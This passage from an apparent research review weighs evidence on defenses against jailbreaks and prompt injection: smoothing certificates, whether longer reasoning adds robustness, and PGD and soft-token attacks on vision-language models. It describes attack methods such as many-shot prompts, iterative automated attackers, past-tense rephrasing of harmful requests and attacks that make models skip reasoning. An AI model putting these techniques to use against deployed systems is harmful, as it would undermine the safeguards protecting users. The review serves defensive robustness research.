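$$0.165\,e^{-0.112k}+0.043,$$

which gives a success rate of about 10% after ten changed characters and never falls below 4%. They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, in which the suffix fails with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and estimated $\varepsilon$ from measured attacks. In their worked example, ten copies are enough for a 95% chance of blocking the attack. However, the estimate comes from suffixes that nobody had optimized to survive random edits, and they assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the edits. An attacker who averages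 over random edits while searching, as EOT does for images, could make $\varepsilon$ much larger, and the 95% would no longer apply.

The guarantee of Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, has a similar gap. Their defense garbles each copy of the prompt and then repairs it, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing, before the model sees it. They prove that a vote over $N$ copies leads to a refusal with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if a single copy does so with probability

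$$a\;\ge\;\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}}.$$

With ten copies and $\varepsilon=0.05$, Lin and colleagues' theorem requires $a$, the refusal rate on the attacked prompt, to be at least 0.89. The theorem is correct about voting, but the attacker chooses that prompt. Cohen and colleagues' theorem uses the vote on one image to limit how far the vote can fall on any nearby image. Lin and colleagues' theorem has no such limit, so an attacker who finds a prompt that survives garbling and repair can lower $a$ until the condition fails.

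*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argues that random character edits can also stop a model from understanding ordinary prompts, and proposes edits that keep the meaning. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, randomly remove parts of the prompt and train the model to cope with the gaps. They report that their Llama 3 model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless prompts, compared with 74.3% for methods that edit characters. Gradient-based attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time, down from 84.2%. The 1.2% was measured against particular attacks and is separate from the certificate, which covers only attacks that change a limited number of tokens.

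### How many tokens a certificate covers

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, extended the Gaussian argument to text without assumptions about the attack. They certify a detector that gives a prompt a score between 0 and 1 for how harmful it is, averaged over many random versions of the prompt. In one version of the method, each token has a probability β of being replaced by a blank. If the attacker changes $d$ tokens and the average score was $p_A$ before, it is afterwards at least

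$$p_A-(1-\beta^d).$$

$\beta^d$ is the probability that blanks cover all the changed tokens, in which case the detector can't distinguish the attacked prompt from the original. Otherwise, the bound assumes the worst case. Suppose the detector needs an average score of 0.5 to flag a prompt and scores 0.99 on the original. If half the tokens are blank, the guaranteed score after one changed token is 0.49, which is below the threshold, so the certificate doesn't cover even one change. With three quarters blank it covers two changed tokens, and with nine tenths blank it covers six, but the detector would then have to recognize a harmful request from a tenth of its tokens.

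The measured radii are correspondingly small. Replacing tokens with random other tokens works at least as well as blanking them out, and a GPT-4o detector using this method had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens on harmful requests. A Llama 3 detector had an average radius of 6.41 when the attacker could change only a region at the end of the prompt. According to *CluCERT* (2025), certificates based on blanking out words are also ineffective against attacks that rewrite a prompt while keeping its meaning, which usually change many more words than these radii cover.

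Chen and colleagues compared the certificates with a strong white-box attack that adds a 20-token suffix. The attack cut most deterministic defenses to almost 0% robustness on 50 prompts, but SmoothLLM and two other randomized defenses still appeared to be 62% to 88% robust. Chen and colleagues don't believe these higher figures, because 20 tokens are enough to change what a prompt means to a detector. For example, a suffix could ask the model to refuse and explain the danger, which makes the request look harmless. They conclude that the randomness obstructs the attack's search, as it did for several image defenses. The certified radius of 6.41 tokens doesn't support the higher figures, because it is far shorter than the suffix.

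All these methods certify a yes-or-no decision about a prompt. Chen and colleagues describe a way to certify a language model's whole answer, by having a judge label each answer as safe or unsafe, but they consider this hard to do in practice and certify only detectors. One obstacle is computation. According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), which studies how much the certified radius shrinks with fewer samples, smoothing needs tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input, and here each sample would be a complete generated answer. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), certifying word-by-word generation and instruction following is still a challenge, and current guarantees don't cover most attacks on a model's safety behavior.

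## What is the evidence that longer reasoning makes language models robust?

Longer reasoning has no certified guarantee of robustness, so the evidence for it consists of measured attack success rates, which are only as informative as the attacks used. The claim began with experiments by Zaremba and colleagues on o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied computation only by requesting more or less reasoning effort, the same setting that improves answers to ordinary questions. Because this setting isn't tailored to any particular attack, they hoped the gains would extend to unforeseen attacks, which adversarial training can't guarantee.

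### Tasks with unambiguous rules

A model can give a forbidden answer because the rule is unclear or because it fails to apply a clear rule. Zaremba and colleagues wanted to study the second kind of failure, so most of their tasks have rules that make it clear whether the attacker has won.

In the arithmetic tasks, the model has to add two numbers, multiply them, or solve a problem from MATH, a set of competition problems. The prompt also contains a marked block of text that the model is instructed to ignore. The attacker can write anything in the block except the marker that closes it, and tries to make the model give one of three wrong answers: 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.

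Two other tasks are closer to real use. In one, the model answers a factual question using a web page, where the attacker has inserted instructions to output a particular word. In the other, the model has to follow a set of clear rules from OpenAI's guidelines, and the attacker writes the whole request.

The study used three main automated attacks. The many-shot attack fills the attacker's text with invented examples of a model giving the answer the attacker wants, so that the real model continues the pattern. The attack is the same for every model, and the attacker strengthens it by adding examples. In the second attack, a smaller reasoning model writes an attack, receives a description of how the target responded, and uses it to write a better one. It repeats this until it succeeds or has made 25 attempts.

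The third attack needs white-box access. Before a language model processes a token, it converts it into a list of numbers called an embedding. An ordinary attacker can only choose among the embeddings of existing tokens, but a "soft token" can have any values, so an attacker can adjust it by gradient descent much as PGD adjusts pixels. The attacker

1. collects reasoning chains that the model writes for a set of training problems, at several amounts of computation;
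2. adjusts the soft tokens to make each collected chain, followed by the attacker's wrong answer, more probable;
3. inserts the soft tokens into new problems and counts how often the model gives the wrong answer.

Users of a commercial service can't submit soft tokens. Zaremba and colleagues included them to see what an unrealistically powerful attacker could do.

### Where attack success fell toward zero

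The table summarizes the results by task and attack.

| Task | Attack | Effect of longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and MATH | Many-shot | Success falls toward zero at any fixed prompt length |
| Arithmetic and MATH | Automated, up to 25 attempts | Success falls |
| Arithmetic and MATH | Soft tokens | Success falls on nearly all tasks, but enough tokens still work |
| Web page with added instructions | More and more injected instructions | Success reaches zero in most settings |
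| Harmful requests | 35 published jailbreaks | Robustness rises almost steadily |
| Harmful requests | Automated, up to 25 attempts | Little change |
| Perturbed images | Perturbations computed on other models | Accuracy rises by a few points |

Zaremba and colleagues reprint a reasoning chain that shows how the extra text can help. The many-shot examples all ended in 42, and the model's reasoning first raised that as a possible answer. The model then returned to the instruction to ignore the block of examples and answered only the question outside it, calculating that 66 × 53 is 3,498. A model that has to answer immediately cannot go back to the instruction.

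A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that the model is robust. When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the correct answer, the attack failed at the lowest amounts of computation. Its success rate rose as the model reasoned longer, then declined toward zero. Zaremba and colleagues believe that the model at first lacked the computation to do what the attacker asked, since it had to solve the problem before multiplying the answer by seven.

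The plots for the automated attacker show the total computation that the target used over a series of attempts, and a series ends at the first success. If the attacker succeeds on the second attempt, the target has answered only twice, whereas a failed series contains 25 answers. Failed series would therefore use more computation even if the model reasoned equally long each time. This could produce part of the downward trend, unless the plots group the series by the requested effort.

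The soft-token attack is the closest to a white-box attack on an image classifier. With no limit on the size of the embeddings, the optimization pushed them to more than 1,000 times their normal size, and a handful of these tokens brought the success rate close to 100%. Zaremba and colleagues then capped the size at that of an ordinary embedding. With the cap, longer reasoning lowered the success rate, but attacks with enough tokens still worked well at every level of computation tested. The model had the most trouble when its own task was hard and the attacker's goal was easy.

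Zaremba and colleagues say they are less sure that the capped attack is as strong as it could be, because the cap makes the optimization harder. The gradient may also weaken the attack, because step 2 treats each collected chain as fixed, although the model may write a different chain once the soft tokens change. The attack that broke CLC-NN similarly ignored how the defense responds to the input and still succeeded, but optimizing with this kind of gradient can also miss successful attacks.

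The web-page attacker could add more injected instructions but couldn't change the rest of the page, and the goal was always to make the model output the same word. An attacker who rewrites the injection after each failure could do better.

### Harmful requests

Results on refusing harmful requests were mixed. Zaremba and colleagues took 60 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of questions that a model should refuse, and combined each with 35 published jailbreaks. For each request they averaged the scores of the worst 10% of responses, which approximates the success of an attacker who knows in advance which jailbreaks suit that request. By this measure, robustness rose almost steadily with computation.

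Zaremba and colleagues then gave requests from the same benchmark to the automated attacker, which could devise any attack. It succeeded within a few attempts at every level of computation, and there was little evidence that longer reasoning helped. The many-shot attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on these requests. When they rephrased the requests as questions about the past, its success rate rose to as much as 25%, again with no clear benefit from more computation.

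Zaremba and colleagues attribute these failures to ambiguity. For example, the model refused to explain how to plagiarize academic work without being caught, but when asked how people had done so in the past, it described common practices such as copying without attribution and advised readers to uphold academic integrity. The automatic grader counted this as a violation, but Zaremba and colleagues found nothing illegal in it. The automated attacker often removed the harmful intent from a request, in which case answering may be the correct response.

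This explanation fits the results on the clear rules, where longer reasoning helped against the same kind of attacker. But the results on harmful requests would look similar if the attacker had found better jailbreaks than the 35 published ones. Telling the two explanations apart would require a grader that applies the same policy as the model. The explanation is also only limited reassurance for a company that wants to prevent misuse, because many real policies depend on intent and context.

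### Forty human attackers

OpenAI also hired forty people to attack o1-preview by hand at five reasoning settings. They tried to obtain erotic content, help with illegal acts, extremist content or encouragement of self-harm. The settings came in random order, and the attackers didn't know which one they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each setting. Zaremba and colleagues then tried every successful prompt on the other four settings.

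| Reasoning setting | Average attempts per successful attack | Implied success rate per attempt | Prompts from other settings that also worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 11.0 | 9.1% | 36% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 6.0% | 30% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6.4% | 21% |
| 4 | 15.9 | 6.3% | 20% |
| 5 (highest) | 22.6 | 4.4% | 19% |

This is the study's most realistic test, and the gain is real but moderate. The implied success rate per attempt is one divided by the average number of attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker with 25 attempts would succeed at least once about 91% of the time at the lowest setting and 68% at the highest. The average number of attempts hardly changed between settings 2 and 4, and with only 20 successes per setting, the differences among the middle settings could easily be due to chance.

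The last column probably exaggerates the effect, because each setting was tested on a different set of 80 prompts. The prompts tried on setting 1 had all succeeded against a model that reasoned longer, while those tried on setting 5 had all succeeded against a model that reasoned less. If longer reasoning makes a model harder to attack, the prompts tried on setting 1 were stronger than those tried on setting 5.

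### Perturbed images

A version of o1 that accepts images also classified pictures from Attack-Bard, a set of adversarial examples with perturbations of up to 16/255. The images had fooled GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, 45% of the time. o1's accuracy rose with more computation, but only from about 54% to 60%. Its accuracy on the unperturbed pictures rose by a similar amount, from roughly 88% to 93%. Longer reasoning may therefore have improved the model's image recognition in general without making it more resistant to perturbations.

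Nobody had optimized the perturbations against the model under test, so this was a transfer attack. Transfer tests overstated the robustness of many image defenses, and even in this test the model lost about a third of its accuracy on the perturbed images.

### Four conditions

Zaremba and colleagues list four things that a model needs in order to respond safely under attack:

1. it can separate its input into parts, such as instructions and data;
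2. there is a specification of what it should allow and refuse, and of how to resolve conflicts;
3. it knows the specification, either from training or because the prompt contains it;
4. it can apply the specification to the case at hand, including unusual cases that an attacker has constructed.

Their evidence concerns only the fourth, and they don't consider even that one solved. The arithmetic prompts supply the other three, since they mark the attacker's text, state the rule and contain nothing that contradicts it except what the attacker wrote. An email assistant has a harder task because a message from a colleague may contain a legitimate request or an injected one. Without a rule for telling them apart, the assistant has nothing to apply, however long it reasons.

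They also make clear that both models can still be broken, and leave open whether attack success would approach zero in every setting with enough computation. Some attacks instead target the amount of reasoning, making the model think too little or waste its effort.

### Replication on open models

Few outsiders could check these results, because OpenAI's models are private and, as Wu and Xiang point out, the paper gives little detail about how it increased computation. Wu and Xiang ran similar tests on twelve openly available reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters, including versions of DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and Phi-4. To control the length of the reasoning chain, they

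- cut it off when it reached the budget and prompted the model for its final answer;
- added a word that prompts the model to continue if it tried to stop early.

They tested reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. For these results they judged only the final answer, as OpenAI's study did, so the attacker gains nothing from what appears in the reasoning chain.

The prompt injection test used 500 prompts, each containing a main task, some text to work on, and an unrelated question hidden in that text. In one example, the task is to explain a law on financial reporting, and the text ends with a question about what books are made of. If the answer mentions paper, the model has followed the injected question. QwQ-32B, one of the larger models, ignored about 35% of the injected questions with 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% with 16,000.

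Longer reasoning also helped most of the models keep secrets. In a second test, the prompt contained a passcode that users tried to extract, and the share of attempts QwQ-32B withstood rose from about 60% to 80%. OpenAI's study hadn't covered this kind of attack.

Refusal of harmful requests didn't improve with longer reasoning. On 450 requests from 45 categories, Qwen3-8B refused about 70% at every reasoning budget, and the other models' rates also changed little. Wu and Xiang suggest ambiguity as the reason, as Zaremba and colleagues did. But the requests were plain questions without jailbreaks, so the test measured ordinary refusal more than resistance to attack.

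Wu and Xiang attribute the gains to explicit rules in their prompts, which the models had more room to recognize and apply with a larger reasoning budget. The injection prompts contained a rule against following instructions in the data, and the passcode prompts contained a rule against revealing secrets. The harmful requests came with no such rules, so the models had to rely on their training. This explanation matches the second and third of Zaremba and colleagues' conditions.

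The replication shows that the effect isn't limited to OpenAI's models, but it has two weaknesses as evidence of robustness. A budget of 100 tokens cuts off a model that normally writes a much longer chain, so part of the improvement may come from letting the model finish. Wu and Xiang also acknowledge that they used simple attacks that weren't designed to defeat reasoning. A model that resists 75% of fixed injections could resist far fewer from an attacker who can revise them.

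### Measurements on current models

On newer models, the effect of reasoning effort is small or inconsistent. The clearest independent measurement comes from *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small language model to write prompt injections by rewarding it for each success against the target. The paper tested this attacker on 560 cases in which an AI agent shops, works with code repositories or handles everyday tasks. It counted an attack as successful if any of ten injections made the agent carry out the attacker's task.

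Their main target was GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model released in 2026. The attack succeeded in 48.4% of cases at low reasoning effort, 45.0% at medium and 43.6% at high. Success fell with more reasoning, as in the earlier studies, but by less than five percentage points in total, and each figure has a sampling error of about two points. Yin and colleagues also trained the attacker against Terra at medium effort and didn't retrain it for the other settings. An attacker trained against high effort might remove the difference.

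In the same experiments, two earlier methods of training an attacker had a 0.0% success rate against Terra at medium effort, even with ten attempts per case. The untrained attacker never succeeded against Terra, so it received no reward and learned nothing. Yin and colleagues solved this by first training it against weaker models, in order of difficulty, until it could occasionally beat Terra. An evaluator who had only the earlier methods would have reported that Terra was completely robust, and might have credited its reasoning.

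*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), a study of jailbreaks that target the reasoning process, found no steady trend either. It tested GPT-5-mini at minimal, low and high effort on 50 harmful requests. The attack succeeded most often at low effort, and the paper concludes that raising effort alone doesn't reliably improve robustness. With 50 requests, though, a difference of a few percentage points would mean little.

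A very small test of the Indian model sarvam-105b shows how unstable such comparisons can be. In *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026), injections succeeded in 4 of 23 cases with reasoning and 7 of 24 without it. In the pilot, reasoning seemed to help a great deal, with injections succeeding in 1 of 11 cases with it and 5 of 12 without. In the follow-up, injections succeeded more often with reasoning, in 3 of 12 cases compared with 2 of 12 without.

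Anthropic published a larger comparison in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the tests it ran before releasing the model. The table shows the share of prompt-injection attempts that succeeded with extended thinking on and off, without the additional filters that Anthropic uses in its products.

| Setting | Model | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.41% |
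| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 17.44% |
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.29% |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.39% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 6.21% |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 6.04% |
| Browser use | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 4.30% |
| Browser use | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Browser use | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 1.01% |

Thinking lowered the attack success rate in four of the nine comparisons and raised it in five, but only three of the differences are large. Thinking lowered the rate in two of those three. In the third, browser use, Opus 4.8 was nearly twice as vulnerable with thinking as without it. The same model was much safer with thinking in the coding tests, so the effect depends on the setting as well as the model.

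The attacks also differ between settings. For coding, Anthropic used an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan that had optimized its attacks on earlier models over the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. For computer use, the tool optimized its attacks directly against the 14 test scenarios. The browser tests used attacks by professional red-teamers, who look for weaknesses in a system by attacking it, in 129 web environments. Anthropic calls these attackers deliberately powerful, since real ones rarely know the exact scenario or get so many attempts. But the tests compare some thinking with none, so they can't show whether a long chain of reasoning is safer than a short one.

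In tests by Anthropic and by Yin and colleagues, the choice of model mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With thinking on, replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 cut the attack success rate in browser use from 31.5% to 3.70%. Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded in 93.8% of cases against GPT-5.6 Luna and 45.0% against its sibling Terra at the same reasoning effort.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits the model's resistance to prompt injection largely to adversarial training, which the o1 study had avoided, with an automated red-teaming agent called GPT-Red. The model withstood an average of 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, which place malicious instructions in outside content, up from 96.23% for the previous model. OpenAI also says that reasoning helps its models follow safety rules and resist attempts to bypass them. But the two models differ in many ways, so these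 figures don't show how much of the improvement, if any, comes from longer reasoning.

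## Does extra inference compute help a model that is not already robust?

Longer reasoning pushed the success rate of several text attacks on o1 toward zero but helped little against perturbed images, and Zaremba and colleagues did not explain the difference. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (Tavish McDonald, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, ICLR 2026) offers an explanation, the "Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis" (RICH). Under this hypothesis, extra computation at inference adds more robustness when the model's training data better reflects the components of the attacked input.

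One hypothesis is that reasoning about a rule can help only if the model can follow instructions on attacked input. An ordinary model has never seen adversarial perturbations, and a perturbation may disrupt everything it does with an image, including following a rule about it. Adversarial training teaches the model to handle perturbed images, and other training teaches it to follow instructions. McDonald and colleagues argue that the model can then combine these abilities through compositional generalization, even if it never saw a security specification and an attack together in training. If the hypothesis is right, models that are already robust should gain the most from extra computation.

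### Three versions of LLaVA

The main experiments use three versions of LLaVA-v1.5, an openly available model that connects an image encoder to a language model. The scores are averages over two captioning and two question-answering benchmarks under attack at 4/255.

| Model | Adversarial training | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | None | 1.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA | Image encoder fine-tuned on perturbations of up to 2/255 | 20.1 |
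| Delta2LLaVA | Encoder pretrained, and model then taught to answer questions about images, with perturbations of up to 8/255 | 61.5 |

### A rule against text in the image

In the first test, the image shows baseball players and contains the text "You are too stupid. I will not answer anymore." The attacker has white-box access and runs 300 steps of PGD at a budget of 16/255 to make the model repeat that text. The prompt asks for a description of the image, either alone or with a security specification that tells the model to describe only the parts that aren't text.

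McDonald and colleagues wrote the start of the model's answer, a correct description of the players, and the attacker's text has to come after it. The model can therefore follow the rule by stopping after the description. They measured the attacker's loss, which is high when the model assigns the attacker's text a low probability.

| Model | Loss without the specification | Loss with the specification |
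|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2LLaVA | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The specification helped the most robust model, made almost no difference to the second and didn't protect the third, LLaVA. It may even have made LLaVA easier to attack, but each figure is an average of only two runs, and LLaVA's runs without the specification differed widely.

The gain for Delta2LLaVA is hard to interpret because the attack was already failing without the specification. If the loss covers the whole text, a loss of 12.4 gives the attacker's text a probability of about four in a million, and a loss of 21.1 gives it less than one in a billion. A user would see a harmless description either way. The specification made the attacker's text less likely, but the test doesn't show it stopping an attack that would otherwise have worked.

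The attack may also have been too weak. With the specification, Delta2LLaVA's loss was 21.2 after 100 steps and 21.1 after 300, so the search had either nearly reached its best result or become stuck. McDonald and colleagues used a step size of 0.1. If that is on the same 0-to-1 scale as the budget of 16/255 (about 0.063), each step was larger than the whole budget. Smaller steps, random restarts or a different loss might have found a better perturbation.

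Without the prepared answer, the specification had little effect on any of the three models. When the researchers replaced the answer with random tokens of the same length, Delta2LLaVA's loss was 11.3 without the specification and 12.3 with it. They suggest that the prepared answer makes stopping more likely, and the attacker's text less likely, because the model has already done what the prompt asked. In ordinary use, though, a model has to write its own answer.

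### Repeating the specification

In the second test, the attacker changes a one-word answer about the color, shape or texture of an object. The prompt tells the model to trust the accompanying text if the image conflicts with it. In one example, the text is "A red soccer ball sits in the grass", repeated $K$ times. The three models hadn't learned to write long reasoning chains, so repeating the text was a simple way to add computation.

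The table gives the average number of PGD steps before the attack succeeded, over twelve combinations of image and question. McDonald and colleagues stopped each attack after 100 steps.

| Budget | Model | $K=0$ | $K=1$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | LLaVA | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| 16/255 | FARE-LLaVA | 18.8 | 24.7 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
| 16/255 | Delta2LLaVA | No success | No success | No success | No success |
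| 64/255 | LLaVA | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| 64/255 | FARE-LLaVA | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| 64/255 | Delta2LLaVA | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |

At the larger budget, five repetitions multiplied the number of PGD steps the attack needed by about 2.5 for Delta2LLaVA, 1.4 for FARE-LLaVA and 1.2 for LLaVA. FARE-LLaVA gained more at 16/255, where the attacked images are closer to those it was trained on. In a variant of the test at 8/255, its average rose from 63.0 steps to 86.3. LLaVA's average rose proportionally more, from 6.0 to 10.0, but an attacker can easily run ten steps.

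These results fit the hypothesis, but they provide little evidence about reasoning. The repeated sentence in the example contains the correct answer, so a model could resist the attack by ignoring the picture. Most of the benefit also came from the first copy of the sentence. In a smaller test on one image at 64/255, McDonald and colleagues repeated random tokens instead, and the number of steps for Delta2LLaVA still rose from 15.5 to between 18.0 and 37.5. Some of the gain may therefore come from a longer prompt, whatever it contains.

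The number of steps also measures the attacker's effort more than the model's robustness, and here the attacker needs only a few dozen more.

The perturbed images are better evidence for the mechanism. When the attacker wanted LLaVA to call a ball a cube, PGD added what looked like noise and the ball kept its shape. Against Delta2LLaVA, PGD made the ball look like a cube, and the cube was more convincing when the prompt contained the specification. The robust model's answer still depended on what the picture showed, so the attacker had to change that. But with a budget of 64/255, a quarter of each pixel's range, the original label may no longer be correct.

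### Reasoning about Attack-Bard images

McDonald and colleagues tested actual reasoning on Attack-Bard, a set of perturbed images that OpenAI had used to test o1. The models chose a label either immediately or after describing the image in up to 500 tokens. The three LLaVA models chose from 30 labels and the two larger models from 1,000, so the two groups' results aren't comparable.

| Model | Clean images: immediate → reasoning | Perturbed images: immediate → reasoning |
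|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2LLaVA | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% |

The paper concludes that only the two adversarially trained models gained significantly on perturbed images, and that model size doesn't explain the difference. But the set has only 200 images. With reasoning, the adversarially trained FARE-LLaVA got 19 more of them right, and the standard LLaVA got 13 more. LLaVA's gain had a p-value of 0.042, which missed the paper's significance threshold of 0.01 but would have passed the more common threshold of 0.05.

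Reasoning helped the adversarially trained models by about the same amount on clean and perturbed images. It seems to have made them better at recognizing images in general, and adversarial training let them keep that benefit under attack. Adversarial training made a bigger difference than reasoning. Without reasoning, Delta2LLaVA's accuracy on perturbed images was 24 points higher than LLaVA's, while reasoning added 11 points at most.

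Another experiment shows why reasoning may fail. The three LLaVA models described the perturbed images, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose a label from the description alone, with little or extensive reasoning. LLaVA described a picture of an American coot, a black water bird, as an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" at both reasoning levels. Delta2LLaVA described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude chose the wrong bird with little reasoning and the coot with more. Overall, more reasoning didn't help Claude when the descriptions came from LLaVA. The setup exaggerates the problem because Claude never saw the images, but reasoning can't recover details that the first model has lost.

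### InternVL before and after adversarial fine-tuning

InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B is a vision-language model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. McDonald and colleagues fine-tuned its image encoder on perturbations of up to 4/255, then tested both versions on Attack-Bard with different thinking budgets. Longer reasoning added little robustness to the original and significantly more to the fine-tuned version. For a picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the fine-tuned model mentioned the snout 28 times in 2,048 tokens of reasoning and answered correctly. The original mentioned it four times, but its reasoning concluded the snout was absent, and its answer was wrong.

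That test offered the model only the labels that occur in Attack-Bard. With all 1,000 ImageNet labels and budgets of up to 64,000 tokens, the pattern was much less clear. Accuracy on perturbed images stayed between roughly 8% and 15% for every version. The original model improved up to about 8,000 tokens and then mostly leveled off, while the fine-tuned versions went up and down. A possible explanation given in the study is that fine-tuning damaged the model's other abilities. This is the only model in the study trained for long reasoning, so it is the closest test of the original claim about o1, but its result depends on which labels it is offered.

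### Attacks on a model while it reasons

None of these experiments combines a white-box attack with a long reasoning chain. The PGD attacks targeted models that gave one-word or partly prepared answers, and the reasoning tests used images perturbed in advance for other models. An attacker who optimizes the image against the reasoning might remove the gains.

Earlier evidence of this comes from *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024), which ran PGD against three models without adversarial training. One was a version of LLaVA that had learned to write a short explanation before its answer. The table gives its accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions, all of which it answered correctly with reasoning when it was not attacked.

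| What the model does | What the attacker tries to change | A-OKVQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | The answer | 0.74% | 1.13% |
| Reasons first | The answer | 36.22% | 56.96% |
| Reasons first | The explanation and the answer | 21.88% | 49.27% |
| Reasons first | The answer, while making the model skip the explanation | 12.02% | 22.39% |

The attacker also raises the probability that the output starts with a fixed phrase such as "The answer is", so that the model skips its explanation. Reasoning seemed to make a non-robust model much more robust, but an attack designed for the reasoning removed more than half of that gain. The rest may be real, or a better attack might remove more of it. Nobody in these studies ran the same attack on Delta2LLaVA or the fine-tuned InternVL.

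### Comparison with defenses for image classifiers

The results for the nine iterative defenses agree with the hypothesis on one point, which is that extra computation couldn't replace adversarial training. They differ on models that were already adversarially trained. The iterative defenses gave these models no reliable improvement, but Delta2LLaVA did gain from the specification.

One possible reason is that an iterative defense can use only the attacked image and the network's own parameters, while LLaVA's prompt contains text that the attacker can't change. A model that can still read and obey that text has a reliable source of information. On this view, extra computation helps by giving the trusted text more influence.

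Contrary to the hypothesis, newer test-time defenses for CLIP report better results on ordinary models than on adversarially trained ones. *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation* (2026) reports average gains of 45.0 and 50.9 points on two ordinary CLIP models. With FARE's adversarially trained encoder, the gain on one dataset, Caltech101, was 19.0 points. *T-VSS* (2026) reports an average robust accuracy of 41.0% on an ordinary CLIP model and 22.0% on an adversarially pretrained one, where the defense added 9.7 points. The two tests may have used different datasets and attacks.

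If these figures are right, the hypothesis doesn't extend to defenses that work without instructions. But a non-robust model appearing to overtake a robust one is a familiar sign of a weak attack. *SS-TPT* (2026), another method of this kind, tests two of its models with only ten steps of PGD. Until someone attacks these defenses with exact gradients and many more steps, their gains on ordinary CLIP models are weak evidence against the hypothesis.

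### Later evidence from reasoning models

Later tests on reasoning models without known adversarial training fit the hypothesis better. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes a transfer attack on o3, an OpenAI model that can reason about images. Visual reasoning added little robustness. In some cases o3 detected suspicious artifacts in the picture but still gave the answer the attacker wanted. This differs from LLaVA's failure, in which the content of the picture was lost.

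*The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs* (2025) compares versions of InternVL 3.5 with and without thinking. The 8B and 14B thinking versions did worse than their non-thinking counterparts. On images unlike the training data, longer reasoning rarely corrected a wrong answer, which the model usually settled on early and with high confidence. The result supports the broader idea that reasoning helps less on unfamiliar input, but it doesn't test that idea under attack because the images weren't adversarial.

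### From images to text

Researchers can test the hypothesis on images by varying the amount of adversarial training and the perturbation budget, but text has no such scale. In OpenAI's tests, longer reasoning did little against automated jailbreaks, possibly because the rule was ambiguous. Yet one could argue that reasoning should help a great deal against a jailbreak in plain English, because its components are all ordinary, familiar words.

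Soft tokens are the closest equivalent to a perturbed image in language models, and OpenAI's results with them fit the hypothesis, since longer reasoning helped once Zaremba and colleagues capped the tokens' size. To test the hypothesis directly for text, researchers could adversarially train several copies of one language model to different degrees and attack each at several thinking budgets. McDonald and colleagues recommend combining adversarial training with extra inference compute, but mostly for security applications, because adversarial training can reduce performance on ordinary inputs.

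## Does the defense depend on keeping the reasoning hidden?

Zaremba and colleagues judged o1 only by its final answers, because users of the model can't read the full reasoning chain. An attacker who could read it might find what they wanted there even when the final answer was safe. Part of the robustness credited to longer reasoning may therefore depend on keeping the chain secret.

### A key or an undisclosed design

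In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if its design fell into enemy hands. Only the key has to stay secret, because after a leak an army can replace a short key much faster than a whole design.

Carlini and colleagues turn this principle into two tests for defenses of machine-learning models. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily, and an attacker must not be able to learn anything about the secret by querying the system. Random noise generated separately for each image passes both tests.

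A hidden reasoning chain is better described as an output that the provider withholds than as an undisclosed design, because it is well known that these models reason before they answer. It is like fresh noise in that the model writes a new chain for every request. Unlike noise, a chain may contain something valuable, such as a password from the prompt, and writing a new chain doesn't undo a leak. The chain also depends on the prompt, part of which the attacker may have written. Kerckhoffs' concern still applies, and a defender should know how much robustness would remain if the chain leaked.

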